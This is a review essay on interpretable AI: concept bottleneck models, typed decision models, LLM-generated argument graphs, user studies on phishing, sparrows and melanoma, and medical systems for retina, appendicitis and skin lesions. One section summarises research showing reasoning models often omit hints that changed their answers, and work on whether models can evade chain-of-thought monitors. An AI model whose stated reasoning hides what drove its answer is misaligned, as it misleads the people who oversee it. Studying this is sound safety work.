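Even so, attempts to use this internal information had little success. Fixing the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards changed none of the answers. The best method pushed Qwen's internal activity in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 detected ones, raising the number detected from 65 to 80 of 144. These counts exclude harmless cases, so they don't show how many false alarms the method created.

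Basu and colleagues suggest using the linear classifier as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. That seems more promising than steering, provided it also works on messages from a single source. Its warnings would come without reasons, though, so the clinician would have to find the hazard in the message.

### Arguments written by a language model

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman and colleagues (2025) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim, and optionally further arguments about those arguments. The model also gives each argument a base score. A quantitative argumentation framework then calculates the claim's strength, and the system accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

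Here is an invented example. The claim is that a patient can safely take ibuprofen, with a base score of 0.5. The model writes a supporting argument, that the patient has taken it before without problems, and scores it 0.7. It also writes an attacking argument, that the patient has mild kidney disease, and scores it 0.4. Under the DF-QuAD formula, the claim moves from 0.5 towards 1 by the difference between the two:

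0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65.

The system accepts the claim. A doctor who thinks the kidney disease is serious raises its score to 0.9. The attack is now stronger, so the claim's score moves towards 0 and ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.40, and the system rejects the claim.

Unlike CAM or a CBM, a language model can generate an argument that nobody anticipated. A fixed formula also computes the verdict from the displayed arguments, so a correction always has a predictable effect.

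The scores are the weak part, because nobody can say whether 0.4 was the right number for mild kidney disease, and the model that produced it is a black box. The model may also have left out the most important argument, and the graph doesn't show what is missing. A doctor who already knows how ibuprofen affects the kidneys can easily correct the example, but a patient could not.

### Fixed questions and a stated rule

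Another arrangement leaves the decision rule entirely to people. A "typed decision model" receives a description of a case and a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for every answer rather than text. *Decision Models* (2026) describes how ordinary software can then act on the result under a documented policy, for example by escalating an incident above a certain severity.

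For the lender that refused applicants with career breaks, the questions might be "Was there a career break?" and "Was it parental leave?" The lender would then refuse an applicant only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. This amounts to a CBM whose concepts are questions and whose label predictor is a few lines of code. The lender could change a concept by rewriting its question, without any new training.

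A hand-written rule also reduces the danger from leakage. The hidden code in the blurred moles example did harm because the label predictor had learned to read it, whereas a rule written in advance is not trained on data and so has not learned to use such a code. This protection weakens if developers learn the rule from data. *SemTree* (2026) builds a decision tree from a typed model's answers to 5,243 cases about whether a written rule applies to someone. People can read and edit the tree, but it had learned to treat the answer "unknown" as a signal in itself, which its designers had not intended.

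TypeSafe AI released the best-known typed model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed the 28 papers that appeared within nine days of its release. They found clear savings in time and cost, but no sign that the typed format itself made answers more accurate than reading the same probabilities from an ordinary language model. In one of the studies, 4 of Jev's 510 answers changed when the researchers repeated the request, which would be awkward for a lender that has to treat identical applications alike.

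*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 model configurations on questions from 36 datasets. Jev answered 78.4% correctly, close to the best general language model (80.9%). It did best when the text it received contained the evidence, and fell behind in medicine, finance and law, where questions often require specialist knowledge. This pattern favours asking narrow questions about what a document contains over broad ones such as "Is this applicant creditworthy?"

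A more dangerous weakness is that Jev can fail to recognise when it needs more information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and four general language models on descriptions of patients, with four possible actions, one of which was to ask for more information. Jev's probabilities had the smallest average error of the five, but it recognised only 3 of the 37 situations in which asking was the right action. A rule that receives a confident answer cannot detect that the answer was a guess. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a "none of these" option, which may help.

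A model may also interpret the questions differently from how their author intended. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) separates the name of an answer from its definition, and finds that a model can follow the name instead of the definition. A lender could define "stable employment" to include parental leave and still get answers based on the usual meaning of the words. As with concept names, developers need to test each question on cases where people have recorded the right answer.

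### Is written reasoning enough?

Many language models now write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, so a hospital could ask why it also needs concepts, arguments or typed questions.

Written reasoning often improves the answer. In tests by Duan and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of freely available language models by six to nine points. But they also trained one of these models to answer immediately, using the conclusions of its own reasoning as the training target. This version scored 79.2%, compared with 79.5% for the original with full reasoning. A model can therefore make the same decisions without writing out its reasoning, so a good answer below a sensible paragraph doesn't prove that the paragraph produced it.

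Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what determined its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint. Both models are now old, and their successors may mention such hints more often.

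A model's written reasoning is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer when the problem is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that when a model can't solve a task without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain much of the computation. This may apply to complicated diagnoses, but probably not to a routine loan application, where the model could settle on an answer at once and write the justification afterwards.

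Written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a rule when an applicant is entitled to "the procedure and principles actually applied". The reasoning can differ between two people with the same circumstances, and removing a sentence from it may not change the answer. If the lender uses typed questions and a stated rule, it can at least show which answers led to the refusal and what would have reversed it, although the answers still come from a black box.

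Written reasoning is more useful while developers are building the rule. If a model's reasoning about wrongly refused applicants repeatedly includes parental leave but the list of questions doesn't, the developers can consider adding it. They can then check on real cases whether the addition helps, even if the reasoning wasn't faithful.

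## Do people decide better with these models?

In most proposed uses of concept-based models, a person makes the final decision. For example, a dermatologist sees a suggested diagnosis next to a concept score such as "streaks: 0.9" and decides whether to remove the mole. She may reject good advice or follow bad advice, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients are better off. Researchers therefore have to test the person and the model together, and they have only recently begun to do this for CBMs.

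### What to measure

Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. Let a be the person's accuracy in the cases where the model is right, and b the person's accuracy where it is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

p·a + (1 − p)·b.

In a yes-or-no task, a is the share of the model's right answers that the person accepts, and b is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. If the model is right 80% of the time and the person always follows it, a is 100%, b is zero, and the pair score 80%, the same as the model alone. If the person accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, the pair score 86%. The share of wrong answers that the person accepts, 1 − b, directly measures over-reliance.

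An explanation can improve either number, but it can also raise a and lower b if it simply makes people follow the model more often. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these separate changes, which matter to a hospital that worries most about the model's rare mistakes.

A good experiment also needs at least three groups: one that works alone, one that sees only the model's answer, and one that sees the answer with its concepts. Researchers need the first group to tell whether the model helped and the second to tell whether the concepts did.

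Asking users whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing whether it improves their decisions, but it's a poor substitute. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model, then rate its explanations on a standard questionnaire. Every group's average score was between 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1. A group that received no explanations averaged 0.74, the same as some groups that had seen the concepts and could change them.

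A rise in users' trust is also hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with the model's accuracy, because more trust is harmful when the model is often wrong. A rise in confidence has the same problem, since a doctor who becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to order another test.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people in total (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026). They recruited participants online in the United Kingdom and offered a £5 bonus to the five most accurate in each group. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback.

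The study had four groups. One worked alone, one saw the model's answer (the "label"), and one saw the label and six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected. The fourth group saw all of this and could also click on a concept to correct it and see whether the label changed. Everyone who received advice got eight right labels and two wrong ones, so anyone who always followed the model would score 80%.

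In the email experiment, 363 people decided whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included "time pressure", "problem alert" and "reply request". The researchers removed the senders' addresses because the model had no concept for them. This made the test of the concepts cleaner but the task less realistic, since a strange address is one of the best clues to fraud.

In the bird experiment, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow after seeing three example pictures of each. The concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and they checked the concept labels by hand. This avoided the dataset's usual problem with species-level labels.

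| Support | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, people did better with every kind of support than they did alone. Adding concepts to the label raised scores by two points, a difference that could easily be chance. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But neither group differed significantly from the label-only group, so the results don't show that concepts help more than the label alone.

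The most encouraging result is that people who saw fixed concepts along with the label caught more of the model's mistakes. They correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, while people who saw only the label correctly classified 55%. Perhaps a reader who sees "time pressure" marked on an email without a deadline starts to doubt the label too.

This result is fragile. It barely reached statistical significance, and people who saw the same information but could also correct the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on those emails.

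The sparrow results don't support it either. The overall figures imply that when the model was wrong, people working alone were right about 69% of the time, while people who saw the label, with or without fixed concepts, were right only 50% to 55% of the time. These differences were also not statistically significant, but over-reliance would produce this pattern, and the fixed concepts did not visibly prevent it. All of the measurable benefit in the bird experiment came from people following the model when it was right.

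Participants mostly used corrections as designers intend. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. With the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Answers about sparrows were right more often when participants had corrected a concept (88%) than when they hadn't (79%), but answers about emails were not (82% with a correction, 83% without).

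Bogani and colleagues suggest that this is because the email concepts are vaguer. When two of them labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. If two researchers can't agree whether an email has an "operational tone", a participant's correction may be no better than the model's score. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and two experiments can't separate the effects. For example, people were more familiar with emails and more confident about them, so they had less reason to consult the concepts.

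### The people who never made a correction

About a third of the participants who could correct concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 from the sparrow task, the remaining participants' accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The difference from the label-only group's 79% then became statistically significant, but only narrowly.

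This is the only significant overall advantage of a CBM over a plain label in the experiments, and it depends on an unequal comparison. Random assignment should give each group a similar mix of careful and careless people. But the exclusion removed people who never clicked on anything from one group, and they may also have looked less closely at the birds. Similar people could not be removed from the label-only group because it had nothing to click on. The first group's average could therefore have risen even if the corrections had no effect. The reported figures imply that the 30 people left out were right about 77% of the time, close to the label-only group.

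Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. Their supplementary figures make this reply less convincing, because they show that the exclusion helped in both experiments, and somewhat more with the sparrows. Among people who could correct the emails' concepts, the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 1.65 times those of people working alone, and 2.04 times after the exclusion. With the sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Careful people may have done better in both experiments, and corrections may have given a real benefit with the sparrows.

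Other evidence also supports that benefit. Even among people who made at least one correction during the experiment, answers were better on the birds whose concepts they had corrected, so a careless minority can't explain the difference. But participants chose which birds to work on, and they may have studied those photographs more closely.

The fairest estimate includes every participant and gives correctable concepts a four-point advantage over the label, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was chance. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a difference between 79% and 83% takes about 1,500 answers per group, even if each person's answers are independent of each other, and each group gave about 860. A larger experiment could also require one group to check every concept, which would avoid the self-selection.

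Another flaw affects all the sparrow comparisons. The researchers excluded 38% of their recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 worked alone and only 9 could correct concepts. Those left in the unaided group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. To fill the depleted groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, although the results were similar when they analysed only those 400.

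Even the participants who made corrections missed much of the possible gain. The label predictor classified all 59 test sparrows correctly when given the dataset's own concept labels, so in principle a participant who set all six concepts correctly could have relied on its answer. Yet those who made corrections still got 14% of the birds wrong.

### Clinicians diagnosing melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. The model detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and reports a melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians could see which features the model had detected and an outline of where each one was, but could not correct them.

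Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician identified correctly.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The second increase could easily be due to chance. But the explanations also raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's by about 18%, both clearly significant increases. A hospital that surveyed its doctors without checking their diagnoses would therefore have overestimated how much the explanations helped.

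The clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often once they saw its explanations (79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%). When the model's diagnosis was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

Clinicians may trust a model partly because it repeats what they already think. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the model's diagnosis at 7.6 on average when they agreed with it and 4.8 when they did not. Among the images that both the clinician and the model called melanoma, trust was somewhat higher when the model named the same features that the clinician had marked months earlier. But the two could also agree because they made the same mistake.

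The follow-up gave a better result for explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the model's answer, then diagnosed them again with explanations at least two weeks later. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. That gain is less than half an image per doctor, and 34 doctors improved while 20 got worse.

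The researchers suggest several possible reasons why explanations helped here but not before. The new model was more accurate. It showed only the feature it was most certain about, whereas the old one listed everything it detected, even doubtful findings. The doctors also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. A shorter explanation would be an easy change for developers to test separately.

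Both studies showed the explanations last, to people who had already seen the images. The doctors might have improved a little anyway, through practice or by remembering a difficult case. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the participants that the images were the same, and they cite radiology research that found doctors remember medical images poorly. But neither study had a control group that saw the images again without explanations, which would have shown whether the doctors improved anyway. The follow-up also had no unaided phase, so it can't show how much the AI helped overall.

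The follow-up's model is not a strict bottleneck either, because one part of the network predicts the diagnosis and another predicts the features. The features doctors see may therefore not be the reason for the diagnosis. The study tests whether relevant clinical terms help doctors, and its result would have been the same if the model had not used those terms to reach its decision.

The dermatologists also wore eye trackers or sat in front of a webcam that followed their gaze. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed, both without explanations (19.6 against 14.2) and with them (22.7 against 16.7). This suggests that disagreement makes doctors look again, but cases where doctor and model make the same mistake get less scrutiny.

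It is also unclear which doctors benefit. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles through a magnifying lens gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely examined moles this way tended to become less accurate. This could be because only experts can tell when a feature named in the explanation is absent. The follow-up found no relationship between experience and benefit, but it measured experience by years in dermatology.

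### Reading brain recordings

A much larger gain came from a model that explains its classifications with examples. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, Barnett and colleagues (2024) built a prototype-based model that compares recordings of brain activity in intensive care with stored recordings that experts have labelled. Eight medical professionals sorted 100 recordings into six patterns, once with the model's help and once without. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the model.

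People chose among six possible answers and were wrong more than half the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. The 24-point gain is measured against having no help, so it combines the effects of the model's answer and its examples. The melanoma studies suggest that the answer alone could account for most of such a gain. Eight readers are also too few to represent the profession.

### When real people make the corrections

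Most experiments on corrections take the right values from the dataset or simulate an expert, as in the robot task. Furby and colleagues instead recruited 12 dermatology experts, who each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The experts saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, and could change any score with a slider. Half of them also saw heat maps.

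Experts using the model were right on 78.3% of the images, while the model alone was right on 70%. The study didn't test the experts without the model, so they might have scored 78% or more on their own, in which case the model was useless or harmful. Every expert also had both the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show the effect of either.

Seven of the 12 experts changed concept scores, making 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses. The changes usually brought the scores closer to the dataset's labels or left them about as accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis. Only 14 changes altered the diagnosis. Experts who made corrections were right on 78.6% of their images, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

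Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts from those the experts thought important. This is possible, particularly since its label predictor was a small neural network whose workings the experts couldn't inspect. But the experts changed only two or three of the 22 concepts on the images they worked on, and partial corrections can fail even when each one is correct. With so few cases, the result might also be due to chance.

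The experts agreed with the model's initial diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they made a correction and on 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues interpret this to mean that corrections helped the experts judge how far to trust a model that was right 70% of the time. It is at least as likely that the experts made corrections because they already doubted the diagnosis.

The blackjack study was larger and had better comparison groups. Players had to choose the best move, and the concepts described the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. Half the players had a model that was right 99% of the time. The others had one that was right only 81% of the time, because it was trained on cards that looked different.

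With the better model, players who saw only its advice chose the best move 84.6% of the time, and those who also saw the concepts did so 91.0% of the time. With the worse model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the gain from seeing concepts was just significant. Letting players correct the concepts brought no clear further benefit, and 29 of the 52 players who could do so never did.

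Each group had only 13 players, and Bogani and colleagues object that blackjack is unlike the tasks for which people build CBMs. They also criticise the sliders, because whether the dealer's card is a ten has a yes-or-no answer and a player can't know what a setting of 0.6 would mean. They used on-off buttons in their own experiments for this reason.

People seem able to improve a model by editing its concepts when they are the authority on those concepts. Furby and colleagues describe earlier research in which users of a document recommendation system edited the concepts representing their interests, and the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Users are less likely to be wrong about their own interests than a doctor is about whether a blurred image shows a bone spur.

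### How much can people take in?

Designers limit the number of concepts because long lists seem to overwhelm people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) noted that some methods use hundreds or thousands of concepts, and they put the practical limit at 32 or fewer based on their studies with users. Furby and colleagues therefore put the concepts in a scrolling list. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts.

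A limit of 32 would rule out showing a user all 112 attributes of the usual bird model, let alone the tens of thousands in the medical language model that Basu and colleagues tested. A developer could still show only the few concepts that matter most for each case. But the limit reflects what people find usable, and their decisions could start to get worse at a lower number. To find that number, researchers would have to give different groups the same model with, say, 6, 12 and 30 concepts and compare their answers. Bogani and colleagues kept the number of concepts fixed, so their experiments don't show where decisions start to get worse.

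Even a short, readable model can distract people from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants in total, asking them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its inputs and prediction.

People who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs understood it well enough to predict its outputs better than people who did not see them. But they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their estimates. They were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake it made on an unusual apartment, probably because they had more to look at and paid less attention to the apartment.

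This counts against the idea that readable weights make a model safer. A CBM with a linear label predictor would show the same kind of weights as an additive price model. However, the model in the experiment had no concept detector, so participants could not notice a wrong concept and become suspicious. Noticing wrong concepts may have helped people reject wrong labels in the email study. A sensible precaution is to show users the concepts first and the weights only on request.

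Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked at birds that the model had classified correctly. People who could see the concepts but not change them were less willing to accept the right answer when more concepts were wrong, while those who could change them showed almost no such effect. The difference was small and only just significant, but it suggests that correcting a wrong concept can also help people by showing them when the error doesn't affect the label.

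Using the concepts may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both experiments, active users agreed less than the label-only group that the system could "perform the task better than a novice human user", though their general trust in it did not differ significantly. Some scepticism was justified, since only about 60% of the sparrow concepts that the model detected in its test images were present. That scepticism is more useful than the extra trust in the melanoma study, which came without a clear gain in accuracy.

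### Decisions that matter

No answer in these studies affected a real patient, borrower or defendant. In the studies of emails, sparrows, skin images and blackjack, participants worked through only 10 to 16 cases or games at a time, and the melanoma studies used equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles. In a clinic, most moles are harmless, and a doctor who has seen forty correct predictions in a row may stop reading the concepts. In the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, the number of corrections already fell over ten images.

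Research in clinics has so far concentrated on questions other than whether these models improve decisions. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared an AI system with dermatologists in German patient care, but did not examine explanations or the system's effect on what doctors decided to do. A review of diagnostic tools for cancer, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, of which only eight offered written explanations in terms that dermatologists use.

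In the missing clinical experiment, a hospital would randomly assign doctors to work alone, with a model's diagnosis, with its concepts, or with concepts they can correct. It would follow all their patients long enough to learn the true diagnoses, and report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong. Those cases would be rare if the model was good, so the trial would have to be large. The Swedish breast screening trial shows that a health service can run a large trial.

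Lending and criminal justice need different experiments, because the person reading the explanation may be the one the decision harms. A refused loan applicant needs to notice that "stable employment: no" is wrong in their case and convince the bank, rather than classify anything. The experiments with emails, birds and moles didn't measure whether named concepts help people find and contest such errors.

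## What have they achieved in medicine?

Medical systems differ in how much of a decision they base on named concepts. A model for appendicitis in children is a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), while an eye-scan system uses a map of tissues instead of a list of concepts. Two systems from 2026, for lymphoma and donor kidneys, apply readable rules to medical measurements and have no concept detector. Nearly all the evidence comes from stored records rather than from patients whose care depended on the model.

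### A map of the retina

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to read three-dimensional scans of the retina. One neural network assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy layers, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. A second network uses the resulting map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

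The map is a bottleneck, although the system was built two years before Koh and colleagues named the design. The map holds far more information than ten concept scores, and the second network is opaque. An ophthalmologist can check whether the system found fluid in the right place but cannot see why that fluid led to "urgent" instead of "semi-urgent". The first network learned only from maps that people had drawn, so its training did not encourage it to encode extra clues about the referral in the map, as joint training can.

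Drawing the maps in full would have been very slow, so annotators drew only about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, about as much work as drawing 21 complete scans. The second network learned from 14,884 scans of patients whose correct referral was known.

On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5%. Given the same scans, the two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse. Five of the eight did about as well as the system once they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral. A black box trained to go straight from scan to referral was also wrong for 5.5%, so using the map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

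The maps proved most useful when the researchers changed the scanner. On 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, the system got 46.6% of referrals wrong. The maps showed that this happened because the first network, which draws them, had mistaken unfamiliar textures for extra layers of the retina. De Fauw and colleagues had people draw maps for 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only that network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients, without any new scans being labelled with the correct referral. On a third type of scanner, retraining with just six scans reduced the errors from 10 to 6 in 61 patients.

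These results support splitting a medical model in two, because a new scanner changes how fluid looks in the scan without changing what it means for the patient. They are weaker evidence that a split model outperforms a black box here, since a black box might also adapt to a new scanner after retraining on a few hundred scans.

### Appendicitis in children

Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, apply CBMs to ultrasound images of children with suspected appendicitis. The models predict the diagnosis, the severity and how doctors will manage the case, and clinicians can correct the predicted concepts. Ultrasound is non-invasive and widely available, but earlier decision aids mostly used laboratory values, clinical scores and CT scans instead. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical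 Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models for the Diagnosis and Management of Pediatric Appendicitis* reports that models built on tabular data, such as laboratory values, are still the most common kind, and that developers often explain them afterwards with SHAP.

A public ultrasound dataset from a children's hospital in Regensburg, Germany, has 1 to 15 images per child, covering the appendix, lymph nodes and nearby structures. A swollen lymph node may be visible in only one image, so a model has to combine evidence from several views to determine whether a concept is present, which is unnecessary with a single knee X-ray.

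In *Pediatric Appendicitis Detection from Ultrasound Images*, Hosseinabadi and Sharifi (2025) report that a black box trained on the Regensburg images reached an accuracy of 93.4% and found 89.8% of the appendicitis cases. These results are a poor basis for judging a CBM, because the black box classifies images, while a surgeon has to decide about a child. The accuracy will also be too high if images of the same child appear in both the training and test data, since a network can learn to recognise the child. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same children, none of whom appeared in training.

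### Who decides what a skin lesion shows?

Skin disease seems well suited to concept-based models because dermatologists already describe lesions in standard terms. For years, however, the labelled datasets were small and narrow. Derm7pt, which is widely used, has 1,011 images labelled with seven criteria for melanoma, and PH2 has 200 images. Both lack images of dark skin.

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides a broader dataset, with 3,230 photographs from online atlases and 656 from a collection in which a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. The labels cover 48 terms, such as "plaque", "ulcer" and "scale", which apply to many diseases.

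One dermatologist assigned the labels. A colleague reviewed 323 of the photographs and agreed with 97.6% of the terms the first dermatologist had marked, but this check couldn't reveal any missed terms. Two other dermatologists then labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time.

The 94% figure may overstate how well the dermatologists agreed, because most of the 48 terms are absent from any given photograph. The reviewed photographs averaged 3.3 terms each. If the 94% counts every term, present or absent, the dermatologists disagreed about roughly three terms per image, nearly as many as were marked. It would be more informative to measure agreement on each term only among images where at least one dermatologist saw it.

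Some disagreement is unavoidable with photographs because some terms depend on size. A flat spot is a "macule" if it is less than a centimetre across and a "patch" if it is larger, and a raised "plaque" becomes a "nodule" at a height of one centimetre. A doctor can measure this on a patient, but dermatologists and concept detectors have to estimate it when a photograph has no ruler in it.

Many terms are also too rare for a model to learn. Only 22 of the 48 appear in at least 50 of the atlas photographs, and "blue", "gray" and "burrow" appear in five each. Daneshjou and colleagues used the 22 common terms to turn an existing black box, DeepDerm, into a concept-based model that separates harmless lesions from malignant ones. They tested it on the biopsy-confirmed collection, which neither model was trained on.

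| Skin tone | Black box (AUC) | Concept-based model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| Light | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Medium | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| Dark | 52.8% | 54.2% |

The concept-based model did slightly better overall than the black box, but neither was good enough to use, and both performed close to chance on dark skin. The gain may not come from the concepts, because the researchers trained the concept-based model's final step on 2,787 additional photographs. Retraining the black box's final step on them might have helped as much.

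The label predictor is a weighted sum, so a dermatologist can check its weights for mistakes. Ulcers and visible small blood vessels raise the estimated risk of cancer, as they should. "Scar" has a weight of −0.71, so it lowers the estimate. Many harmless conditions leave scars, but skin cancer can return next to the scar from an earlier operation, and some rare cancers look like scars. Daneshjou and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such cases. Like the asthma rule, this weight may be right on average but dangerous for a particular group.

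### Moving to another hospital

A model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If most of the sick patients in the training data come from one clinic and most of the healthy ones from another, the model can predict the diagnosis from differences in how the two clinics' images look. In principle, this should be less likely when the model has to describe the lesion in medical terms.

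In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tested a concept bottleneck model whose concepts come from medical literature. They used GPT-4 to generate 150 questions for each type of image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", from articles in the medical database PubMed. To train the concept detectors for chest X-rays, they used another language model to label the findings implied by each of the reports that came with 377,110 X-rays. Skin photographs had no reports, so they used GPT-4V to caption 56,590 of them.

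The label predictor is a weighted sum with one addition. A language model states in advance whether each concept should raise or lower the probability of a diagnosis, and training penalises weights that depart from this:

penalty = average of | tanh(w) − w_prior |,

where w is the learned weight, w_prior is +1 or −1, and tanh squeezes w into the range between −1 and 1. This is milder than forbidding the "wrong" sign, which backfired in the robot task, because strong evidence in the data can still overrule the language model.

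The researchers then built ten tests in which each diagnosis was paired with a misleading feature in the training photographs, and the pairing was reversed in the test set. In one, all the training photographs of one diagnosis came from Barcelona and all those of the other came from Vienna. Other tests used sex, age, race or skin colour, the patient's position, and the part of the body instead of the city. Every test had two equally common answers, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The black box in the middle column learned from the same concept labels as the CBM but did not have to base its decisions on the concepts.

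| Test | Black box | Black box with concept training | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, same pairing as in training | 96.7 | 86.9 | 89.7 |
| X-rays, pairing reversed | 17.0 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Skin, same pairing as in training | 95.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| Skin, pairing reversed | 47.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| *Hospital tests only:* | | | |
| X-rays from two collections, reversed | 0.1 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| Skin, Barcelona and Vienna, reversed | 10.0 | 27.9 | 77.5 |

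The black box got 99.9% of the X-rays wrong when the two collections swapped places, so it had learned almost nothing except which collection an image came from. The CBM did much better, but its accuracy still fell from 91.6% to 52.3%, which is hardly above guessing. Its concept scores must therefore have carried a good deal of information about the source of the image. The skin result is far more encouraging, with accuracy falling from 88.2% to 77.5% after the reversal.

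On X-rays, concept training alone brought the black box within four points of the CBM (middle column), so most of the benefit came from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On skin lesions, the bottleneck added another 11 points.

Yang and colleagues also tried a model that combined the same list of concepts with a black-box side channel. Its accuracy on the reversed tests was 30.6% for X-rays and 52.0% for skin, almost the same as an ordinary linear classifier's on the same kind of image features. This model scored its concepts less reliably, using CLIP, so the side channel may not be the only cause of the poor results. Still, they suggest that when adding a side channel recovers accuracy, the gain may come from recognising the hospital.

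These tests are deliberately extreme. Real hospitals differ in many small ways, and hardly any would completely reverse a pattern. On ten ordinary datasets with random splits, the CBM was about as accurate as the best black box on X-rays (73.1% against 73.8%) and six points worse on skin lesions (78.1% against 84.3%). Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin lesions to the lack of a large collection of skin images with written descriptions. A hospital would have to weigh a definite loss of accuracy on familiar patients against protection from a failure that might never happen or might already be hidden in its data.

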